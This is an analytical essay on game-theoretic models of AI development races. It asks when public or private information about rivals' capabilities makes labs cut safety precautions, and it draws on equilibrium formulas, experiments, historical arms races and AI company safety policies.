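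Publishing capabilities therefore makes some races safer and others more dangerous. The average effect depends on how often each kind of race occurs. As μ grows, the chance that all n teams fall below some fixed level of capability shrinks in proportion to 1/μ^n, while the chance that the top two are within some fixed distance of each other shrinks only as 1/μ. For large μ, close races are therefore much more common than races among weak teams, so public information is more dangerous on average.

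With more teams, the gap between the two cases can become very large. For five teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the formulas give a risk of about 1% with private information and 22% with public information.

Adding teams always increases the danger in the public-information case, and it does so in the no-information case unless the teams are already fully safe. With private information, extra teams can make the race safer. At e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0.56 to 0.72 when μ = 1, but when μ = 5 it lowers the risk from 0.03 to 0.01, because it's unlikely that all five teams are weak. Armstrong and colleagues thought that splitting a team would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could somehow forget each other's capabilities.

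### An information hazard

Armstrong and colleagues describe their result as a special case of an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) defines this as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Many of the hazards in Bostrom's catalog involve one party gaining at another's expense. For example, a company can lose its trade secrets to a competitor, which is a hazard of method information. In the race model, by contrast, public information can leave both teams worse off even though nobody steals anything. In the example with capabilities of 1.4 and 1.2, making the capabilities public lowers the leader's expected payoff from 0.93 to 0.40 and the runner-up's from about 0.47 to 0.20.

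A closer match is Bostrom's "unveiling hazard", in which people lose the shared ignorance that made an arrangement work. In insurance, for example, people who don't know which of them will fall ill have a reason to share the cost, but the healthy ones may drop out once they know. Another of his examples is a repeated game, in which two players may cooperate because each wants the other to cooperate next time. If they learn which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, or therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

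The general idea is older than the study of AI. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the point that information can have negative value when people act strategically. The paper constructs games in which adding a well-informed AI leaves the player it is meant to help worse off. The AI could avoid this by committing in advance to reveal nothing. Without that commitment, others can't count on its silence, because it has a reason to speak once it knows the facts. A similar problem could arise in a race. Even if every team would be safer if nobody knew how capable the teams were, a team that thinks it is far ahead may want to prove it.

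### Where the paper's conclusion goes too far

In the 2013 paper's table, moving from private to public information lowers the risk from 0.56 to 0.42 for two teams at e = 0.5 and μ = 1. This contradicts the abstract, which presents the danger as rising steadily with information.

For two teams, it is possible to work out exactly where the comparison changes. When μ is at least 1 + e, the private-information risk is (1 + e)²/(3μ²) and the public-information risk is e/μ − e²/(3μ²). They are equal at

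μ = ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e)

For levels of enmity (e) up to about 0.6, public information is safer when μ is below a crossing point, and private information is safer above it. The crossing point is 1.67 at e = 0.5, about 2.2 at e = 0.25 and about 4.1 at e = 0.1. Less enmity therefore widens the range in which public information is safer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give a different threshold, with (1 + e)³ instead of (1 + e)². The crossing point for e = 0.5 would then be about μ = 2.4, but under the 2013 formulas private information is already safer at μ = 2.

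The paper's claim holds up better at maximum enmity, though not completely. Private information is safer than public information if μ is above 1, but the formulas for the two cases are identical at lower values and at μ = 1, for any number of teams.

In the body of their paper, Armstrong and colleagues write that public information can be safer when μ and e are both low. They suggest encouraging teams to share what they know in those situations and to keep it secret when capability or enmity is higher. The abstract omits this exception. In the journal version, *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) repeated the general claim in the abstract and added only the proviso that the results would have to persist in more realistic models. Bova and colleagues also report that public information can be safer when enmity is low enough.

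Low enmity helps most when information is public, because the runner-up can see that it is behind and has little reason to cut precautions to catch up. At e = 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough for the leader to take every precaution. Weak teams with private information remain dangerous even if they hardly care who wins. For two teams at μ = 1, the private-information risk stays above one third however small e becomes, while the public-information risk falls toward zero.

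This happens because, when e is close to zero, a team with capability x below 1 chooses a safety close to x, so all such teams score close to zero. Being slightly more careful could put a team behind many weaker ones, all of which take fewer precautions, so it holds back on safety to keep one of them from winning. The effect is partly an artifact of modeling a race without luck, in which even a tiny difference in score decides the winner.

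### Which comparison matters for policy

The no-information case is the safest in the model, but a government has no practical way to bring it about. A patent office can publish an invention and a court can stop an employee from passing on test results, but neither can keep a laboratory from knowing how good its own systems are. A ban on laboratories testing their own models might come closest, but it would also prevent them from finding out whether the models are dangerous.

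In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were effectively in the no-information case, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard advanced AI would be to build or which approach would work. That description fits less well today. Leading laboratories test their models throughout development, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final prediction error from much smaller training runs. Laboratories may still not know how far they are from AI that would decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the no-information case as a lower bound on what real competitors know.

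The useful comparison is therefore between private and public information. Trade secret law, confidentiality contracts and government classification can keep a laboratory's capabilities private, while mandatory test reports, public benchmarks and espionage make them more public. In the model with two teams, whether a shift in either direction reduces the danger depends on whether μ is above or below the crossing point.

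Nobody has measured μ or e for the real race, and the available evidence doesn't settle which side of the line it falls on. μ compares differences in capability with the advantage a team gets from dropping all its precautions. Computing power accounts for most of the differences in performance among frontier models, but that doesn't by itself show that μ is high. μ is low if the leading laboratories are only a few months apart and making a system safe would take years, and high if safety work would delay a system by only a few weeks.

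Policies that reduce enmity also affect the case for secrecy. Bova and colleagues study one called a windfall clause, under which companies promise to give a large share of any extreme profits from AI to good causes. This reduces what a company loses when its rival wins. With public information, the leader's safety becomes Δ/(λe), where

λ = (1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

Here τ is the share of profits companies pledge, and d measures how bad a company considers donating its winnings to be, on the same scale as enmity. If companies pledge half their profits and d is 0.2, then λ is about 0.56, and an enmity of 0.5 falls to an effective 0.28. For two teams, this would move the crossing point from 1.67 to about 2.05. Private information would then be less likely to be the safer option.

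Bova and colleagues also found that companies often have a stronger incentive to join such a clause once they know everyone's capabilities. A leader with a rival close behind can see that it would otherwise have to take large risks to stay ahead, so it may be worth giving up some of its winnings. The original model leaves out this benefit of public information because it doesn't let teams make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

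### What the model assumes

The model is simple, so it is easy to see where its results come from. But several of its assumptions could affect how private and public information compare.

**In the model, each team chooses its level of safety once.** Real laboratories adjust as they learn about their own systems and about their rivals. They might become more careful late in the race if they came to believe that their next system was dangerous. They also learn about their rivals' progress late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which others see a company's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag, so each company knows its own current capabilities but only the past capabilities of its rivals.

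The effect of a lead can also depend on timing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to limit its dangers. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, a larger performance gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. In the 2013 model with public information, by contrast, a larger lead never increases risk.

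**The model assumes that all teams have the same enmity**, but a company may fear some competitors more than others. Under public information, the leader's safety depends on the runner-up's enmity rather than the leader's own, because the runner-up decides whether to cut safety to overtake the leader. With a lead of 0.2, the leader would choose a safety of 0.8 if the runner-up's enmity were 0.25, but only 0.2 if it were 1. Knowing how much the runner-up minds losing could therefore matter as much as knowing its capability.

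**A disaster is equally bad for everyone in the race.** Bova and colleagues point out that this assumption could fit a disaster that led to a complete ban on the technology or destroyed everything. It fits less well if the winner could escape most of the damage, because the winner would then take greater risks than the model predicts. The payoffs also leave out people outside the race.

The model assumes that teams can choose any level of safety. In practice, regulators, insurers or customers might require a minimum, and a team may not be able to adjust its precautions that finely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by contrast, gives each country only two options, a moratorium or a race at a fixed safety level of 0.85.

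A legal minimum for safety could make public information much less dangerous. Take the teams with capabilities of 1.4 and 1.2 again, with e = 0.5, and suppose that a regulator enforces a minimum safety of 0.5. The runner-up can't go below that, so the leader can raise its own safety above the minimum, to 0.7, and still win. The risk of disaster falls from 60% to 30%.

Armstrong and colleagues compare cases in which every team has the same kind of information and none chooses what to reveal. Real competitors can advertise a strong result, hide a weak one or spy on each other. Rivals could also infer something from a competitor's choice of what to reveal.

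The model assumes that luck plays no part, so the team with the highest score always wins. A team slightly behind can therefore be certain of overtaking the leader if it cuts its safety by enough, which makes close races especially dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that public information can become the safer case even at high enmity.

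## Why the result can reverse when luck matters

Real research is less predictable than the 2013 model assumes, because a weaker laboratory may happen to try the right idea first. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the model and concluded that public information is more dangerous than private information only when luck matters little. But one of their formulas appears to be wrong, and correcting it seems to remove the reversal in their example.

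Newer models also let competitors respond to each other over time. Public information could then have a benefit that one-shot models leave out, because a company may be more willing to slow down if it can see its rival slowing down too.

### How luck enters the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states that compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Capabilities, safety levels and payoffs work as before, and a state with capability x and safety s has a performance of k = x − s. But now the better performer only has a better chance of winning. The first state wins with probability

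exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how surely the better performer wins. Suppose one state's performance is 0.2 higher than the other's. It wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 88% if m is 10. If m is zero, the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in the 2013 model.

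Decisiveness is low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works, and high when a new technology refines an existing one. Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. OpenAI's accurate forecast of GPT-4's prediction error suggests that the gain from scaling up a known training method is fairly predictable, which points to high decisiveness. The search for new training methods probably involves more luck.

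Luck usually makes a race safer because cutting corners does less to improve a state's chances. Take two states that know they are evenly matched. If one cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about mε/4. By the same reasoning as in the 2013 model, the benefit is (mε/4) × es and the cost is ε/2. Setting the two equal gives

s = 2/(me)

or 1 if that is greater than 1. With e = 0.9, each state chooses a safety of 0.22 when m is 10 and 0.37 when m is 6. Both take every precaution when m is about 2.2 or less. Without luck, the same two states would take no precautions at all, and disaster would be certain.

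### Two opposing effects of revealing capabilities

As in the 2013 model, making states' capabilities public makes them more careful if they turn out to be far apart and less careful if they turn out to be close. Luck changes the size of both effects.

The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from the model's equilibrium conditions, for two pairs of states with public information and e = 0.5. A lead of 0.2 matches the earlier example of teams with capabilities of 1.4 and 1.2.

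| Decisiveness (m) | Risk with a lead of 0.2 | Risk with a lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 2% |
| 6 | 28% | 6% |
| 20 | 64% | 17% |
| No luck | 60% | 0% |

Luck makes the close race much safer. At m = 6, the leader chooses a safety of 0.77 and the runner-up 0.65, compared with 0.4 and 0.2 without luck. The effect on the wider race is mixed. Without luck, a leader who is ahead by 0.5 is certain to win even when fully careful. With a little luck, the less careful runner-up sometimes wins, so the leader drops some precautions to make that less likely.

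The close race is also slightly safer without luck than at m = 20. Similarly, in Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations with public information, risk rose sharply with decisiveness at first, then fell mildly once m passed about 20.

They argue that, as decisiveness falls from a very high level, safety improves faster when information is public than when it is private. When capabilities are public, close rivals perform nearly equally. Even a little luck makes the leader much less certain of winning, so it gains less by cutting corners, and both states become more careful. When capabilities are private, their performance usually differs more. A little luck seldom changes who wins, so the states have less reason to change their behavior.

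Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. They report that private information is riskier when m is below about 6, and public information is riskier when m is above that. The two are close at these values because, without luck, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49% whether information is private or public. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude from the result that policy should favor openness about capabilities early in a race, when progress is uncertain, and privacy in the final stages.

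They also find that the no-information case is never riskier than private information. Each state's safety is then

s = μ / (2e[F(μ) − F(0)])

with a maximum of 1. F(x) is the chance that a state with capability x would beat a randomly chosen rival if both were equally careful. In the illustrated case, this gives a risk of 20% without luck, 5% at m = 6 and zero when m is below about 4.8.

### A likely error in the private-information formula

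The reported switch at m = 6 depends on a formula for the safety of a state that knows only its own capability x:

s(x) = ∫ F(c)^e dc / F(x)^e

The integral runs from −∞ to x, and safety again has a maximum of 1. The formula uses F(x) as the state's chance of winning, which would be correct if both states were equally careful. But more capable states are more careful, so they give up part of their performance advantage. The more capable state still wins if luck plays no role, but when luck matters, its smaller margin changes its chance of winning, and the formula doesn't include this effect.

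Suppose μ is almost zero, so that all states have practically the same capability and know it. The three information cases are then equivalent and should lead to the same level of safety. With e = 1, the no-information and public-information cases both give 2/m, but the private-information formula gives (2 ln 2)/m, or about 1.39/m. The formula therefore overstates the danger of private information.

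The difference is large enough to matter in the illustrated case. At m = 6, the published formula gives a risk of about 43% with private information and 44% with public information, which fits the reported switch. But solving numerically for choices that no state would want to change gives a private-information risk of only about 35%. At m = 3, the numerical solution gives about 13% with private information and 18% with public information.

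These are approximations for one combination of μ and e, so they don't rule out a reversal for other values. But they make luck a weak argument for publishing capabilities. The exception in the 2013 formulas, for low enmity and small differences in capability, is still better supported.

The cubed term in Emery-Xu and colleagues' threshold for races without luck also appears to be a misprint. It is in both the published article and their August 2023 manuscript, but their own expressions for safety without luck give a squared term.

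### When the loser's safety also matters

So far, only the winner's precautions have affected the risk of disaster. But a company that eventually loses a race may still run dangerous tests along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues cover this by making overall safety a weighted average:

γ × the winner's safety + (1 − γ) × the loser's safety

where γ is between 0.5 and 1. A value of 1 gives the original model, while 0.5 means that both competitors' precautions matter equally.

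Risk rises as the loser's share grows. In the no-information case, each state's safety is multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e) before being capped at 1. With e = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, that factor is 0.55. A state that would have chosen a safety of 0.8 chooses 0.44 instead, so the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 56%.

This happens because safety becomes partly a public good. A state that takes precautions still lowers its own chance of winning, but some of the benefit now goes to its rival. The loser is also likely to be the weaker and less careful competitor, so the danger grows when its choices matter more. Emery-Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations with public information.

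Their model has limits that matter for policy. They assume that everyone knows how decisive the race is and that decisiveness stays constant. If a company wrongly believes that small improvements in performance will decide the race, it may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Like the 2013 model, theirs leaves out voluntary disclosure, spying and agreements.

### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that can wait to learn more before they act, which competitors in a one-shot model can't do. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. At the start of every period, both states observe both levels, then decide whether to use the technology and, if so, how powerful a version to use. A state below level 3 may move up a level before the next period.

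A state that uses the most powerful version it knows how to build runs a relatively high risk of disaster. A state at level 2 can reduce this risk by using a weaker version that it understands better. Once it reaches level 3, it can use the technology without any such risk.

Suppose both states are at level 2. Let p be the chance that using the weaker version ends the race, by victory or disaster, and let δ be the chance that it causes a disaster. If both states wait for level 3, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is e/2. Using the technology now avoids that loss with probability p but adds a risk of δ. It is therefore worth doing if

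pe > 2δ

For example, if δ is 1% and p is 20%, a state with e = 0.05 waits and a state with e = 0.3 doesn't.

A laggard at level 1 faces a harder choice. It is more likely to lose if it waits, but it can act now only by using everything it knows, which carries the higher risk. The draft finds that the laggard gambles once pe rises above a second, higher threshold. This means that a gap between the states can be either safer or more dangerous than a tie:

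- If pe is at most 2δ, both states can wait until the technology is safe, and there is no risk in either situation.
- If pe is between the two thresholds, a laggard waits but tied states take small risks, so the gap is safer.
- If pe is above the higher threshold, the laggard uses technology that it barely understands. Catching up would let it compete at lower risk, so the tie is safer.

A leader may also act sooner when it faces a desperate laggard, because winning quickly prevents the laggard from causing a disaster.

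The three-way pattern holds only under certain conditions. For example, the weaker version must be fairly safe, and the risk from the most powerful version must fall in a middle range. The draft also focuses on the least dangerous equilibrium, so real competitors could end up in a more dangerous one.

The effect of sharing methods therefore depends on how much the laggard learns. A state with no realistic chance of winning may stop competing. If it learns enough to have a chance but not enough to catch up, it may start to gamble. If it catches up fully, it may become more careful again. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suspect that more competitors would make openness more dangerous, because each would have less hope of winning by waiting.

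Even sharing safety research can backfire. In one example with e = 0.3, both states use their most powerful technology at every stage if the risk that doing so causes a disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader can hold back too. A discovery that lowered the risk from 18% to 16% could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because the laggard would no longer hold back. Large enough improvements make everyone safer.

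### How quickly competitors see each other stop

Companies may want to stop developing a dangerous technology but fear that their rivals will continue. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop, which they can do only once. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The more advanced firm's technology determines the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and that risk lasts until both have stopped.

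If each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, both stop no later than the point where a firm's proportional gain in profits from continuing no longer exceeds the risk of disaster, assuming its rival's technology stays where it is. For example, if continuing for another month would raise all future profits by 3% but carry a 4% risk of disaster, a firm whose rival had stopped would stop too. Each firm can work this out in advance, so it can stop first without fearing that its rival will race ahead.

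The argument fails when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop after a random delay that averages 1/ω. If the delay is long enough, stopping first puts a firm at too great a disadvantage, because the rival keeps advancing in the meantime. Both firms may then race forever, which makes disaster certain. If detection is fast enough, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. They may still go too far, because each would like to stop second, but under certain conditions on future profits, the average overshoot is at most proportional to the delay.

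Faster detection is less clearly helpful when firms don't trust each other. In an extension of the model, each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops racing. With low trust, rational firms always race. With intermediate trust, they may either stop immediately or race forever. Somewhat faster detection at this intermediate level can rule out the safer outcome, immediate stopping, because each firm then loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. If detection becomes faster still, immediate stopping becomes possible again.

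### Capabilities that stay hidden until release

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible only when the most advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety research does.

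In the version with a deployment lag, L, a firm sees only what its rival has released. A firm that secretly starts racing can therefore build a lead of

L(1 − g)

before its rival notices. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, a six-month lag allows a hidden lead equal to three months of racing. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but it can't take that lead away.

When the danger is low, firms can't sustain pacing however short the lag L is, because racing is too profitable. When the danger is high enough, they can sustain pacing even with a long lag, because neither wants to get ahead of safety research. Transparency matters most at intermediate levels of danger, where firms can sustain pacing only if L is below some limit L*.

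A numerical example shows how strongly this limit depends on the danger. Suppose that the risk of disaster is constant whenever firms are ahead of safety research. The paper's model then has a simple solution. For one set of its parameters, L* is 0.09 units of time when the risk is 0.6 per unit, and 0.61 when the risk is 0.9. At a risk of 1 or more, any lag will do. (These values use g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, with a firm's log profits rising by 2 for each unit of its own capability and falling by 1 for each unit of its rival's.)

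Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators follow their internal progress. This would help because a firm that started racing would face a quick response. It wouldn't guarantee restraint, since racing remains a possible outcome whatever the lag.

The model assumes that an unreleased system poses no risk, so it leaves out important dangers such as accidents during internal testing. It also treats the speed of safety research as fixed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar assumption in its main model, where every competitor learns about safety at the same given rate. Neither model can show whether secrecy would slow safety research.

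### How policies might change these races

None of these models includes patents, trade secrets or licensing, so applying the models to policy requires inferring which parameters a policy would change.

**Spreading methods would probably narrow the gaps between competitors.** In the 2013 model with public information, a narrower gap makes the leader less careful, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* the effect depends on how far the laggard catches up. Spreading methods might also increase decisiveness, because if every team knows a reliable method, the result may depend less on who happens to find the right idea and more on who has the most computing power or cuts the most corners.

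**Exclusive rights might reduce the number of competitors**, since a patent holder might force some rivals out of the race if it could keep them from using an essential method. Suppose two of five teams remain, with e = 0.5 and μ = 5. Under the 2013 formulas, the risk falls from 22% to about 10% with public information, but rises from 1% to 3% with private information. Exclusive rights could also raise enmity, since losing is worse for a company if it is then shut out of the market. Licensing could lower enmity by giving the loser a share of the benefits.

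**Secrecy about capabilities would move a race from public toward private information.** In a one-shot race, this is often safer when capabilities differ widely. But secrecy can also make companies take longer to learn that a rival has stopped or started racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a long enough delay can make mutual restraint impossible.

Secrecy about methods may not have the same effect. A company could keep its training recipe secret while showing rivals that it has paused a training run or telling them how capable its unreleased systems are. In these models, a company needs information about a rival's progress, but not its methods, to know when to respond.

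## What competitors did when they learned or misjudged their position

In the race models, competitors who know each other's capabilities cut safety when they are close together and take more care when they are far apart. The best test would change only what the competitors know and keep the rivalry the same, but none of the available evidence quite does that. The evidence comes from a laboratory game, a study of competing scientists, a few historical races and the safety policies of two AI companies, and each covers only part of the prediction.

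### A race between paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up volunteers online to play rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in the round, whatever the rival did:

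| Player's choice | Points if the rival plays Safe | Points if the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie gave each player 50. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

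Even when the maximum risk of a setback was at its highest, 90%, players had a strong incentive to cut corners a little. In a nine-round game, a player could beat an always-Safe rival by choosing Unsafe once. This carried a 10% risk of a setback but had an expected payoff of about 99 points, compared with 59 for each player if both always chose Safe.

After every round, players saw both sides' choices, points, accumulated risk and progress. This is close to the public-information case, so the experiment can't show how people would behave without this information about their rivals.

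Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their two main preregistered predictions were that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would predict behavior in the race. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64% of the time.

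The claim in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices. The clearest pattern was that players responded to what their rival had just done. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round.

The effect of being behind was smaller and much less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. A step is a fairly large gap in this game, since a player has to choose Unsafe twice against a Safe rival to get one step ahead.

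This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis that averages over all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though this difference isn't significant either. The coefficients also imply that, among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were more likely to choose it again. This may be because people who like taking risks both get ahead and keep taking risks. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is therefore weaker than the title suggests.

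Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their analysis doesn't isolate causes, because each choice depends on everything both players did before. The game also differs from an AI race in ways that could matter a lot. A setback hurt only the player who took the risks, whereas a disaster in the race models hurts everyone. The players were individuals competing for £2 and had no staff, investors or regulators to answer to.

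Players' response to their rivals' choices may be the more useful finding for policy, because those choices showed how careful a rival was rather than how capable. If the pattern is causal, seeing a rival take precautions could make a competitor more careful, much as companies in Fudenberg and Koh's models are more willing to stop if they can see each other stop. An experiment could easily test this by hiding the rival's choices from some pairs and the rival's progress from others.

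### Scientists who can't see their rivals

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They compete to publish first and usually can't see how far their rivals have got. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used this field to study whether competition lowers the quality of research.

Their data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held nearly 150,000 structures by the end of the period they studied. They measured each part of the problem separately:

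- Competition: whether different teams were working on identical or nearly identical proteins at the same time.
- Speed: how long a team spent on a structure, based on the dates of milestones in the project.
- Quality: an index of three technical measures of how well the team had done the work. One is resolution, which reflects how fine a level of detail the experimental data can show. The archive calculates or checks these measures itself, so scientists can't inflate them.

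They also estimated each project's potential. They used facts that scientists knew before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations the project would receive. A high-potential project should attract more rivals because success is worth more.

Hill and Stein found that projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to involve a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished the high-potential projects more than two months faster, and the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

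The pattern seems to come from competition rather than from important proteins being harder to study. Controlling for complexity made little difference to the results. The pattern was also weaker among government-funded structural genomics groups, which aim to cover a wide range of proteins and care less about publishing first. If difficulty were the cause, the pattern should have been just as strong in their work.

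Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment, at roughly $120,000 for a typical structure. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

The study measures competition but doesn't vary what scientists know about their rivals' progress. It shows that secrecy doesn't stop people from rushing, because they can still fear a hidden rival. In the study's model, scientists spend less time on a project when rivals are likely to have started at about the same time, or when the first team gets much more credit than the second. A large gap in credit resembles high enmity in the AI race models.

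Hill and Stein surveyed researchers in several fields and randomly varied how competitive they believed a project to be. Those who believed competition was intense worked faster and did fewer quality checks. This supports a causal effect of perceived competition, at least in a survey, but it doesn't show whether learning a rival's exact position would make researchers more or less careful.

### When governments misjudge a hidden rival

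The race models assume that a team that can't see its rival's capability still knows how likely each possible level of capability is. Real competitors can badly misjudge those odds, and a wrong estimate can be worse than none.

For example, suppose the 2013 model has an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, and one team has a capability of 1.4 while its only rival has 0.6. If both capabilities are public, the leader takes every precaution. If each team knows only its own, the leader chooses a safety of 0.93, so the risk of disaster is about 7%. But if the leader wrongly believes that its rival is at 1.3, it thinks its lead is only 0.1 and chooses a safety of 0.2. It still wins, but the risk of disaster is 80%.

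Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with several historical races in which governments misjudged or discovered a rival's position. Because the cases were chosen as illustrations, they can't show how often the model's predictions come true. Many other things were also changing during these races.

**The Allies overestimated German progress toward an atomic bomb.** Scientists in the United States and Britain feared that Germany would build one first, but Germany never came close. Albert Einstein signed a letter in 1939 warning President Roosevelt about the danger. In 1947, he told Newsweek that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

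Secrecy did harm here to the extent that better information about Germany would have slowed the Manhattan Project. But fear of Germany can't fully explain why the project went ahead with the first nuclear test in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he and others remained worried until after the test.

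The scientists were also learning about the bomb itself. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 it would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the United States knew enough to forecast how long the work would take, and by 1944 the project was costing 0.4% of the country's GDP. Emery-Xu and colleagues see the reduced uncertainty as a rise in decisiveness, because extra effort now had a more predictable effect. The Allies might therefore have sped up even if they had known the truth about Germany.

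**The United States overestimated Soviet forces in the missile gap.** Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 the United States had learned these estimates were wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the true numbers at 40 American missiles and 4 Soviet ones.

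This is a clearer example of harm from secrecy than the bomb project, though Khrushchev made it worse by bluffing. The United States sped up its missile program because it thought it was behind when it was ahead. That mistake helps explain why the buildup started but not why it continued, since nearly all of the growth to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 came after the United States had discovered the error. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the American strategy risky, but they don't show that engineers took fewer precautions because of the supposed gap.

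**Sputnik revealed a close rival and spurred a race.** The United States and the Soviet Union each knew the other was working on a satellite. But the United States underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority in the American program. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Eisenhower then made the delayed American program, Vanguard, a priority again. An American launch failed that December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958.

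Sputnik is an example of harm from disclosure. Before the launch, the United States was fairly relaxed because it didn't know that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and finding out made it hurry. The harm to safety is less clear than the effect on speed. Haste may have caused the failed Vanguard launch in December 1957, but Vanguard had been in trouble before Sputnik.

Secrecy encouraged the United States to race when it overestimated its rival, but delayed the race when it underestimated its rival. An AI company that hides its capabilities can't be sure whether competitors will overestimate or underestimate them.

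Partial disclosure can also mislead. The rocket that launched Sputnik was a version of a Soviet intercontinental missile, so the launch proved that the Soviet Union could build one. It didn't show how many the Soviet Union had, which made Khrushchev's later boasts easier to believe. An AI laboratory could similarly mislead its rivals by publishing one spectacular result while hiding its cost or reliability.

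Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe a case in which secrecy seems to have prevented a race. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990, and no rival started a program in response. Their example of successful openness is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argue that countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which were technically able to build weapons, stayed out of a race partly because they knew how far behind they were. But the treaty also offered help with civilian nuclear technology, and a country that violated it risked retaliation, so knowledge of the gap may not have been the main reason.

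The race models leave out the possibility that a competitor will use military action when it learns it is losing. In the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the losing bloc often did this to stop the winner from deploying its AI. If that is realistic, revealing a large lead could be dangerous even when it lets the leader take more precautions.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

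Two leading AI companies have written policies that tie some of their precautions to what their competitors do. These policies show which facts about rivals the companies consider relevant, but they are not evidence of how the companies will behave under pressure.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to bring the risks of its own models down to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, added an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, covers three situations:

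- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This applies "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay its own work if necessary.
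- A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or one that accompanies a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

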